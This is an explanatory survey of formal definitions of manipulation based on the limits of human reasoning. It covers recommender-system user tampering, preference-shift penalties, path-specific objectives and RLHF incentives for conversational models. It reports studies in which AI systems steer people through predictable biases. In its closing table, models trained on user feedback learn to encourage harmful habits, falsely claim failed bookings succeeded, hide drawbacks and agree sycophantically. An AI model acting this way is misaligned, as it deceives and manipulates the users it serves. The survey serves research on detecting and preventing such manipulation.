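# Applying Bounded-Rationality Definitions of Manipulation to Conversational Language Models

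## What does it mean to define manipulation by the limits of human reasoning?

Manipulation is influence that works through weaknesses in how a person forms judgments, rather than through reasons the person could examine and reject. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as something people do to one another. Software now picks the videos people watch, ranks the news they read and, as chatbots, argues with them, so researchers need a definition precise enough to apply to machines. One family of definitions starts from findings in psychology and economics about the limits of human reasoning. Researchers developed these definitions mainly for recommender systems, which choose what appears in a feed, and for agents that learn by trial and error. It is much less settled whether they also fit conversational language models.

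Verbal definitions for language models already rely on the same idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as social influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which a person tests the evidence and finds that it holds. A manipulator circumvents or weakens the person's ability to test it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that defining manipulation as bypassing someone's reason misclassifies some cases. People take testimony at face value when they trust the source, which bypasses reasoning but isn't manipulation, while charm and peer pressure can manipulate someone without bypassing their reasoning.

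A definition based on bounded rationality answers part of this objection because it concerns errors in reasoning rather than reasoning as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry traces the term to the economist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s wanted to replace the all-knowing decision-maker of economic theory with one whose information and computing power match those of real organisms. Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by attention, memory, computation or information, and so open to predictable error. Predictability matters because a system could do little with random errors but can exploit errors that tend in a known direction. On this view, a system manipulates a person when it gains by using predictable errors in their reasoning to steer them. Trusting a reliable witness is not such an error, so ordinary testimony doesn't count as manipulation,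 though charm remains a hard case.

Simon's own example of bounded choice, satisficing, shows that manipulation under this definition requires little trickery. A person who satisfices takes the first option that meets a preset threshold. Someone choosing a flat this way rents the first acceptable one on the list, so a website that orders the list by the commission it earns can profit without saying anything false. The habit is sensible, since looking at every flat takes time. It counts as an error only against some standard, such as what the same person would have chosen after seeing the whole list.

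### States, actions, rewards and four inputs

The formal versions use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state describes the situation at one moment, an action is something the decision-maker can do in that state, and a reward is a number that scores the result. A policy is the rule the decision-maker uses to choose its next action. A Markov decision process consists of the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a video recommender, the state might be the viewer's current tastes, the action recommending a video, and the reward the minutes watched.

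To say that a system in such a process exploits a person's errors, a researcher has to specify four things: a human model, which describes how the person's beliefs, preferences and choices respond to what the system does; the actions open to the system; a state of the person that someone can measure or estimate; and a baseline against which to measure the system's influence.

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes an experiment with all four parts: a human model, a set of system actions, a state and a baseline. People repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiley or a sad face. Before each choice, a trained system, the adversary, decided which squares would give a reward. Its aim was to make the person favour one square fixed in advance, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply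 reward the target more often. The human model was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, trained on the choices of 484 people who played without an adversary. The system's actions were the possible assignments of reward on each trial, and the state was the network's running summary. The baseline was 50%, the even split one would naively expect from equal rewards.

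The 157 people who then played against the adversary chose its target 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary mostly worked by assigning rewards to the target when the person was about to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square.

The same adversary reached 76.4% against its own human model, and the drop to 70% shows that the model is only an estimate. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that the people who supplied the training data came from a different pool. Individuals also differ in how easily they are steered. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, studied reward-steering on similar tasks and classed 36% of subjects as resistant. It also found that a person's behaviour beforehand predicted how well the steering would work.

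The choice of human model can determine whether an effect appears. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant left human teams alone for ten rounds of a joint task, then tried for fifteen rounds to damage their decisions. Scores fell significantly below the level projected from the early rounds for the thirteen teams whose attacker used a machine-learned human model. For the twelve teams whose attacker used a hand-built cognitive model, the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The comparison covers only 25 teams, but the difference between the two attacks was itself significant.

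There is no ready-made model of human reasoning on which to base such a definition. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict what a person will do from their beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which infer beliefs and goals from what the person does. A definition of manipulation needs both, because someone must estimate the person's state and predict how an action will change it. The paper describes a long-running trade-off between accuracy and generality. Assuming full rationality gives predictions for any situation, but they are wrong. Lists of biases are more accurate in individual cases but give little guidance about which bias will dominate in a new situation. Machine learning does well with enough data, and an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological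 theory on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. However, those gambles had stated odds and payoffs, and models of this sort often struggle outside the domain they were trained on.

### A worked example from prospect theory

Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, work with a human model simple enough to compute by hand. It comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risky options. Two distortions enter. Subjective value grows more slowly than the reward itself, and people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. For an option whose outcomes have probabilities p and rewards R:

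true value = sum of p × R

perceived value = sum of w(p) × R^0.88

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.6

Under this formula, a person treats a 1% chance as if it were nearly 6%, and a 90% chance as if it were about 70%. Wu and colleagues place a person in a starting state with two actions, a and b, that lead to further states with different rewards.

| Option | True value | Perceived value |
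|---|---|---|
| a | 2.3 | 2.07 |
| b | 2.5 | 1.86 |

Option b is better and looks worse. A person who goes by perceived value picks a and gives up 0.2 on average, or 8% of what b is worth. (A sentence in the paper names a as the option with the higher true reward; its own figures show that b has it.)

In Wu and colleagues' choice rule, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its perceived value, so people don't always take whatever looks best. The person picks option a about 53% of the time, while someone with undistorted perception who followed the same rule would pick it about 48% of the time. How much of the person's behaviour is attributed to the bias therefore depends on the baseline. It is roughly five percentage points compared with this unbiased but noisy chooser, and all 53 compared with a perfect maximiser, who would never pick option a.

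So far, the rewards have been fixed and the person has erred unaided, so no one has been manipulated. Manipulation begins when a system that has the formula can choose the options. Suppose it offers a choice between a sure $3.50 and a ticket with a 1% chance of paying $100, and states the odds truthfully. The ticket is worth $1 on average, but its perceived value is about 3.3, against 3.0 for the sure payment. A person who goes by perceived value takes the ticket, which saves the system an average of $2.50 each time.

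Wu and colleagues apply the same logic to an opponent. In their system, a police force allocates 400 patrol hours across 35 intersections in San Francisco, and the biased person is an opportunistic criminal. The reward at an intersection is the number of recorded crimes divided by the patrol hours, but the criminal perceives it inaccurately. The program searches for the allocation that minimises his actual reward while keeping the chance that he reaches any of three sensitive intersections below 30%. The solution reduced that chance to 19%. This was a computation on crime records with no human subjects, so it shows that a planner can solve the exploitation problem once it has a human model, but not how real offenders would respond.

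The example also raises a dispute about what counts as an error. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who overweight small chances know the true odds but prefer to act as if the odds were different. If so, choosing *a* is a matter of taste, and a system that offers it isn't exploiting an error. The distortion also seems to disappear when people learn the odds by sampling outcomes instead of reading a description, so a human model fitted to written gambles could mispredict the same people in other settings. Wu and colleagues avoid the dispute by writing the true reward into the problem, which someone has to do for any definition of this kind.

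### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they vary along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. These axes help show how much of the ordinary idea of manipulation a definition based on the limits of human reasoning captures.

A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues formalize this with causal influence diagrams, which map how variables affect one another. The incentive exists if a path runs from the system's actions through the person to its reward. A bounded-rationality definition requires such a path and also requires it to pass through an error in the person's reasoning. The added requirement is useful because some incentives to change people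 are benign. Software that orders maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it would be useless otherwise. If its reward rises only when students learn, it exploits no error and doesn't count as manipulative under this definition. Requiring an incentive is a problem for language models, however, because they can also learn manipulative phrasing by imitating their training text, with no reward for its effect on the reader.

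Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour serves its objective; they make no claim about consciousness. The adversary in the two-squares game plausibly qualifies, since it chose among alternatives by their predicted effect on the person. But the definition's basic condition, gain through error, does not require planning. A system trying moves at random might exploit a bias once and never again, and Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts such accidents is too loose. The bounded-rationality definition therefore captures intent only when the system uses a model of the person, explicit or learned, to select its actions.

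Wu and colleagues' equations leave out covertness, the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They have no term for what the criminal knows about the patrol planner. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, because a person who sees the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and one who sees it and does not agree has been coerced. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) more cautiously treats covertness as common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A countdown timer that hurries buyers who know what it is for would count as manipulation under the error-based definition but might not under one that requires covertness.

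The definition only partly covers harm. The person loses 0.2 in their own payoff by choosing a, and that loss is a harm. This measure fails when there is no agreed payoff, and Carroll and colleagues expect arguments over which shifts in belief or preference are harmful to be politically fraught. Steering people through a bias can also benefit them. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one of their adversaries to bring about a fair outcome in a social exchange game. A definition based only on the system's gain and the person's error would classify that adversary the same way as one trained to produce an unfair outcome.

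Other definitions combine the axes differently. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition it credits to Carroll and colleagues, under which a system manipulates if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. This definition requires concealment but not error or harm, so it overlaps with the bounded-rationality definition mainly on incentives.

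### What changes when the system talks

The adversary in the two-squares game could reward the left square, the right, both or neither on each trial. A language model can produce any sentence, so nobody can list its actions and test the model of human behavior against each one. It can also invent the options a person chooses from. Liu (2025), in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines*, imagines a student who asks for study resources and receives a free textbook, a reasonably priced course and an overpriced "platinum package" that adds little. The package is there, in effect, to make the course look like the balanced choice.

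Conversational manipulation also targets beliefs, while the earlier examples targeted choices. A choice of square is recorded as a click and has a known payoff. Researchers have to infer a person's belief about a diet or a political party, or ask about it, and they often have no table showing which belief is better to hold. Checking whether the system's statements are true does not solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps another person off a plane by describing real, recent crashes, and Liu notes that a correct answer can still contribute to overconfidence.

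The relationship between the user and the system also builds over turns. Wu and colleagues assume a person without memory, whose next choice depends only on the current state. Liu observes that early framings persist in a conversation. Later replies also draw on any trust the earlier ones earned. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025) reports that agents instructed to lead simulated users to poor decisions commonly first agreed with the user's goal, then recast the decision by stressing its risks, and then gradually introduced the alternative that suited the agent. Average manipulation scores rose from 5.59 in the first round to 6.57 in the second, and longer interactions made the manipulation more effective. A modeller can keep the Markov framework by including the history in the state, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with a record of button presses and smiley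 faces. For a conversation, that state would have to include how much the user trusts the system and how close they feel to it.

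## How do the definitions for recommender systems work?

The formal definitions grew out of a change in how engineers train recommender systems. Reinforcement learning can train a recommender to maximize clicks over the long term, not just the next click, and large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) traces concern about this method to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned in 2019 that such a system might learn to change its users' interests and beliefs, since users with predictable tastes are easier to serve. Researchers then worked on how to show that a system has an incentive to change people, measure the change, remove the incentive, and decide whose preferences to use in judging the outcome.

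### Causal influence diagrams and user tampering

The basic tool is the causal influence diagram, which Tom Everitt and colleagues provided in 2021. It is a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Action nodes stand for the system's decisions, utility nodes for its rewards, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow means that one variable affects another, except that an arrow into an action node marks something the system can observe before it decides.

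The diagram helps to find the variables that a system could gain by controlling. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the test. Let U be the total reward. The system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative action a:

expected U, with X behaving as if the system had taken a ≠ expected U

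The test changes X while everything else carries on as it would under the optimal policy. If the reward still changes, the system's actions affect the reward through X. A first check doesn't require this calculation, because a theorem shows that a diagram allows an incentive to influence X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from an action to X and then to a reward. The chain shows only that the incentive is possible, and whether a particular system has it depends on the numerical values in its model.

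Kasirzadeh and Evans drew the diagram for a news feed. It has nodes for the record of recent clicks, the recommendation and the reward, and another node, θ, for the opinions and interests that clicks don't reveal. A thought experiment shows why θ is needed. Two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. One arrow runs from θ to the next click record, and another runs from each recommendation to the later θ, because reading can change people's opinions and interests. These arrows complete a chain from recommendation to opinion to click record to reward.

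Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this chain user tampering and define it at two levels. Tampering is *learnable* when the system can affect θ and doing so would raise its expected reward. The system *exploits* tampering when, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from a baseline: what it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This second definition is broader than the ordinary idea of manipulation. Suppose a music service plays accessible jazz first because listeners who start there click on more of the catalogue later. That service exploits user tampering, even though no listener has made an error.

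Everitt and colleagues studied reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that scores it. Their remedies look relevant to recommenders because users supply the clicks that earn reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these remedies don't transfer. User tampering changes the user's chance of clicking but not the reward for a click. Several remedies also require that the hidden variable, here the user's interests, has no effect on the state the system sees next. A recommender could not learn what to recommend without some trace of those interests in its state.

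To find out whether a learning algorithm would discover the chain, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users and three sources of political articles: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. Here θ was the user's probability of clicking on an article from each of the three sources. A "strong left" user started at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. They added a rule that an article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on their own side's articles later, with every probability capped at 0.75. They based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

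The recommender used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and improves the estimates by trial and error. Its only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many of those the user had clicked. It made 30 recommendations per user, and each click earned one point.

For partisan users, the learned policy had three phases. In roughly the first quarter, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the other side, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now preferred more strongly. This strategy can increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses about 0.3 expected clicks, so seven of them lose 2.1. Fifteen later left-wing articles make up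 the loss if the user's chance of clicking on each has risen by 0.14. The centrist, whom the rule did not affect, mostly received centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so they showed only that the algorithm finds and uses such an effect when it exists, without being instructed to. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with the best-performing source earned similar rewards, but polarised users only by chance. Tampering therefore got hardly more reward than ordinary service, yet the algorithm kept learning it in repeated training runs.

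The definition of user tampering assumes very little about human psychology. The diagram needs only the arrows into and out of θ, and the simulation models psychology with one hand-written rule. The actions are items from a fixed catalogue. A researcher does not need to measure θ to show that a system can learn to tamper. To show that a deployed system exploits tampering, however, the researcher would need the policy from the imaginary world, and constructing that world requires a model of how recommendations change people.

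### Natural preference shifts

A diagram can show that a recommender has an incentive to change users, but not how much it would change them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, set out to predict the size of this change before deployment. They represent a user's tastes at step t as a list of numbers, u_t, and an item of content as another list, x_t. The user's engagement with the item is u_t · x_t, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. At each step, the recommender offers a slate of items and the user picks one. The recommender can observe the slates and choices, but not the user's tastes.

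The method therefore assumes that a user with tastes u_t picks item x_t with probability proportional to the item's share of the slate multiplied by exp(β × u_t · x_t). A larger β makes choices less random. A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next tastes. Training passes that distribution through the choice rule and compares the predicted choices with the real ones. Once trained, the network can simulate users of a recommender that nobody has deployed. The program draws a slate from the new recommender, simulates a choice, adds both to the history and repeats.

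Tastes also change for reasons unconnected with the recommender, so a predicted change isn't yet a sign of trouble. Carroll and colleagues want to compare it with the natural preference shift, the way tastes would develop without the system's influence. Ideally this would be the path of someone who could see and process all the available content. No such person exists to supply data, so they use a recommender that picks at random as an approximation. They then measure the distance between the tastes a policy produces and a "safe" set of tastes:

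distance = sum over t of the expected value of (x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe)

The first product is how much the user likes what they picked, given the tastes they now have. The second is how much they would have liked the same item with their safe tastes. A large gap means that the content pleases only the person the system has produced. Carroll and colleagues calculate the distance from two kinds of safe tastes, the initial ones, u_0, and the natural ones, u_t^nat. Subtracting both distances from engagement and rescaling gives the training objective, which adds up over time the expected value of:

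x_t · u_t + ν₁ (x_t · u_0) + ν₂ (x_t · u_t^nat)

The first term is ordinary engagement. The second rewards content that the user would have enjoyed at the start, and the third rewards content that they would have enjoyed after their tastes had drifted naturally. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the second and third terms count, and in the experiments all three terms have equal weight. Neither of these two terms is enough alone. For example, a system trained only to match initial tastes would be rewarded for keeping people's tastes from changing.

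In the simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposites. Users start near 130°, and under the random recommender most drift towards 80°. If a recommender has moved a user to 270° and the user picks an item there, the item scores 1 against the user's current tastes, −0.77 against their initial tastes, and −0.98 against their natural tastes at 80°, for a total of −0.75. If the user had stayed at 130° and picked an item there, the total would have been 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64.

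Carroll and colleagues made users near 270° choose less randomly. A recommender can serve these users more reliably, which gives it an incentive to move other users toward 270°. They trained "myopic" recommenders, which optimize only for the next choice, and long-horizon ones, which also count later choices. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated users. Both training and scoring used oracle dynamics, meaning direct access to the true rules for how the simulated users change.

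| Engagement measured by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalised long-horizon policy's summed score was 16.05, against 6.33 for the unpenalised one. The penalised policy was trained on that sum, so the gap is less impressive than it looks. The separate scores that make up the sum are more informative. Without the penalty, users ended up with content that they would on average have slightly disliked at the start. With the penalty, engagement measured by users' current tastes fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it is about 30%.

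A real designer would have no access to the true rules. When Carroll and colleagues trained policies on their learned model instead, the penalised policy scored 15.52 under the true rules and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The penalised policy also ranked higher under the learned model, but the unpenalised policy scored 7.17 there, more than twice its true score, so the estimate hid much of the problem. The data were also favourable, because in half of the training histories the recommender behaved randomly most of the time, which made the natural shift easier to learn. A platform without such records would have to extrapolate further.

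The simulated users are boundedly rational. They expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the present one, which is a form of availability bias, the habit of judging what is likely by what comes easily to mind. They then drift towards tastes that such feeds would satisfy. The penalty does not depend on this bias, so the system would receive the same penalty for the same drift if users forecast their feeds perfectly.

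This method requires much more from the human model than user tampering does. The designer must know the choice rule in advance and learn from data how tastes change. The estimates stayed close to the best possible ones when the choice rule was moderately wrong, but got worse as the error grew. The actions were six kinds of slate. The measured state is a set of tastes inferred from clicks. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, which would take more, and more varied, data to capture.

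### Path-specific objectives and the delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues try to ensure that the system gains nothing by changing people, rather than penalizing it for doing so. They call part of a state *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example, because it may be unethical to rank them in code and a system that set out to shift them could do damage. They call the rest of the state *robust*.

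The path-specific objective scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state, z, developed as it would have done under some default action:

score of action a = expected U under a, with z as it would have been under the default action

In the diagram, this removes the arrows into z from the system's present and future actions and from the robust state. No chain from action to reward can then pass through z, so by Everitt's theorem the incentive disappears. The system can still respond to z, and it may still affect z by accident.

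In a small example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in and takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as "delicate" and score every action as if the person were still on the path. Under that assumption the short route is blocked, so the robot takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short route, because it still responds to where the person actually is. A simple penalty for pushing would have worked just as well here, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody can say what the penalty should be.

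Farquhar and colleagues also tested the path-specific objective on a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good but shouldn't try to change users' tastes. The objective slowed the drift in preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, and loyalty developed as before.

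Removing the incentive did not stop the drift. Users in this simulation became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests, and accurate ones changed them faster. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling. The comparison also fits a predictable bias, which matters only when someone exploits it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be manipulable but stable, since most people keep theirs despite influences from many directions, though they have no proof and regard the question as empirical. Carroll and colleagues doubt this strategy of removing the incentive because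 recommenders that cannot reason about influence may still change people in systematic and unwelcome ways.

The designer must also decide how z would have developed under the default. The most principled choice is to simulate a trusted policy. Less demanding options are to use a rule for how z usually changes or to keep z fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans object to one version of keeping z fixed, which is rewarding a system according to a fixed model of the user's preferences. Someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep receiving little political content because the model would be out of date.

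No experiment can measure these effects over more than one step. The click record after the first recommendation affects later rewards both directly and through the user's tastes, and a test on real users cannot produce one effect without the other. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by using a simulation, where they can calculate what z would have been.

Their human model therefore has to predict what the delicate state would be under a default that may never happen. Either the actions must include a sensible default or a trusted policy must supply one. Someone also has to observe at least part of the delicate state, which Farquhar and colleagues concede can be hard for psychological states such as beliefs.

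### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Penalties and path-specific objectives both protect some version of the person's preferences without explaining why that version should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the choice of version explicit. It extends the Markov decision process to a Dynamic Reward MDP, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of world states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action. R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ, so the same event can be good for a person in one cognitive state and bad for them in another.

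A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the courses θ could take, compared with the system doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

In the main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob rates each showing at −100 in his original state but would rate it at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. The table gives the total score for showing him conspiracy theories ten times in a row, compared with zero for leaving him alone.

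| Whose evaluation counts | Score for ten showings | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step (real-time reward) | +800 | Influence him |
| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | +1,000 | Influence him |
| Bob as he was at the start (initial reward) | −1,000 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he would have been without the system (natural shifts) | −1,000 | Do nothing |

Real-time reward is the closest match to current recommenders, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues liken standard language-model training to final reward. In Bob's case, a recommender under real-time reward loses 100 on the first showing and gains 100 on each later one, so influencing him yields a net gain from the third showing. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other.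 If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, the system always has an incentive to influence the user when the horizon is long enough.

Using the initial preferences can cause problems, even though the table seems to favour them. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training starts, maximising initial reward means keeping him that way, even if he later changes his mind by himself. Maximising initial reward can also push people away from the preferences designers meant to respect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he hates it. Maximising his original preferences means encouraging him anyway, which leaves him with a life he rates at −10 per step. Scoring by natural shifts also favours encouraging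 him, since he would have kept the ambition without the assistant. This scoring method gives up any chance of helping people improve on how they would have developed alone.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each of the other four has a problem. Looking only one step ahead removes some incentives but favours clickbait, which earns immediate reward and erodes trust later. A system that may maximise real-time reward only when θ follows its natural course often has nothing left to do. Another objective requires that the person would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. This permits influence that the person would welcome in all of those states, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction.

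The remaining objective uses a single privileged reward function throughout. Carroll and colleagues count earlier work on correcting for cognitive biases as an example. A definition of manipulation based on error is another, because it needs a standard for what counts as a mistake.

Better data would not settle which objective is right. If the action in Bob's example were playing opera to someone who dislikes it at first and comes to love it, many people would approve of the influence, even though the numbers and the mathematics would be the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to determine the correct way to score a problem from its formal structure. Their analysis assumes that the designer already knows every cognitive state and how each action changes it, which is far more than anyone knows about people. It also assumes there is a do-nothing action to measure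 influence against. The cognitive state, θ, includes beliefs and emotions as well as tastes, so this formalism can represent the most about a conversation but also requires the most measurement.

### An adversary tested on people

None of these four papers tested its definition on human subjects, and none of the definitions requires a person to make an error. The experiments by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, which are older than most of this work, are much closer to exploiting bounded rationality. The researchers steered real people towards a behaviour fixed in advance, so nobody had to decide which preferences were legitimate.

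For the two-squares game, Dezfouli and colleagues adapted an existing online task to fetch rewards from a server, which let the adversary adjust to each participant during the game. The same framework also succeeded in the social exchange game and in a test of response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. This range matters because the adversaries didn't rely on a list of known biases and could exploit any regularities the network had learned from people's choices in a task.

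It is less obvious that people in the two-squares game reasoned badly. They saw the result only of the square they chose, and because of the adversary's timing, the target did give better results in their own experience. A careful learner with the same evidence might also have come to favour it. Their weakness may have been limited information, which bounded rationality includes, rather than poor inference. Failures of response inhibition are more clearly mistakes, because the task itself requires the person to hold back the action.

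The method's assumptions were unusually easy to meet in the laboratory. Everyone played the same simple game, so the adversary had only a few possible actions. The adversary could also compute the state from recorded moves, so nobody had to ask participants what they believed or wanted.

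## Does training give conversational models an incentive to change their users?

A recommender has an incentive to change its users when its choices can affect its reward by changing them. Whether a chatbot has the same incentive depends on where its reward comes from. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and no user affects its score. People usually enter at a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), when developers ask them which of several replies is better. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

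Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chatbots, give the usual formula for training a reward model. For a conversation x, training adjusts the scores r to minimise:

−log σ(r(x, chosen reply) − r(x, rejected reply))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The formula includes the evaluator's choice but not the reason for it. Suppose evaluators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 73% of the time. The reward model fits those choices best by scoring the wrong answer one point higher, since σ(1) is about 0.73, and training then rewards the chatbot more for the wrong answer. Carroll and colleagues discussed this kind of case in their 2023 review of manipulation and concluded that, without constraints on its behaviour, a system trained with RLHF probably has an incentive to win approval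 by any means possible.

The evaluators in this example are usually paid workers, not users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model generally knows nothing about its evaluator, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Training on users' own reactions removes this protection, because a conversation reveals a lot about the person who will give the thumbs-up. It also puts the user in the same position as the viewer whose clicks reward a recommender. The resemblance is very close for social chatbots. Nie and colleagues state that their goal is to increase engagement, meaning how regularly people use the chatbots and how much they use them each time.

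The incentive is weaker than in the recommender simulations because the reward model normally stays fixed during a round of training, so nothing the chatbot writes in that round changes anyone's mind. People become involved again between rounds, when the company releases the new model, collects reactions and trains again. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions this way, eight of them after the public launch. Carroll and colleagues suspect that in recommender systems such retraining can favour long-term manipulation even when each round optimises only short-term results.

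### Influence diagrams after 2023

In their 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues found no work that applied causal influence diagrams to language models. One obstacle is deciding what the nodes should be. A person's beliefs and preferences may not separate cleanly, and a trained network may represent the world in terms that match neither.

Later papers have used the diagrams for other purposes. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw a diagram of its own decision, consult it before acting and revise it afterwards. The diagram helps the agent act safely, but it doesn't show whether training rewards a model for influencing users.

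*MONA* (2025) comes closer with a theorem about which variables an agent has an incentive to control. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a chain runs from each action to every later reward:

action → present state → next state → … → later state → later reward

The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. MONA instead trains the agent on one step at a time and adds an overseer's approval to the reward. This removes the incentive to control later states but leaves an incentive to control the present state and the approval.

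If the state includes the user's state of mind, the theorem applies directly to conversation. A chatbot trained on whole conversations could gain by building a user's trust now and exploiting it later. Training on one reply at a time removes that incentive, but the chatbot would still gain by winning approval for the current reply, whether or not the reply deserved it.

### Training on simulated users

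Williams and colleagues tested how much harm this smaller incentive can do by training models on conversations of one or two turns, in four settings where they expected problems.

| Setting | Turns | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
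| Action-advice | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political-questions | 1 | Asks about a politicised topic in a way that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

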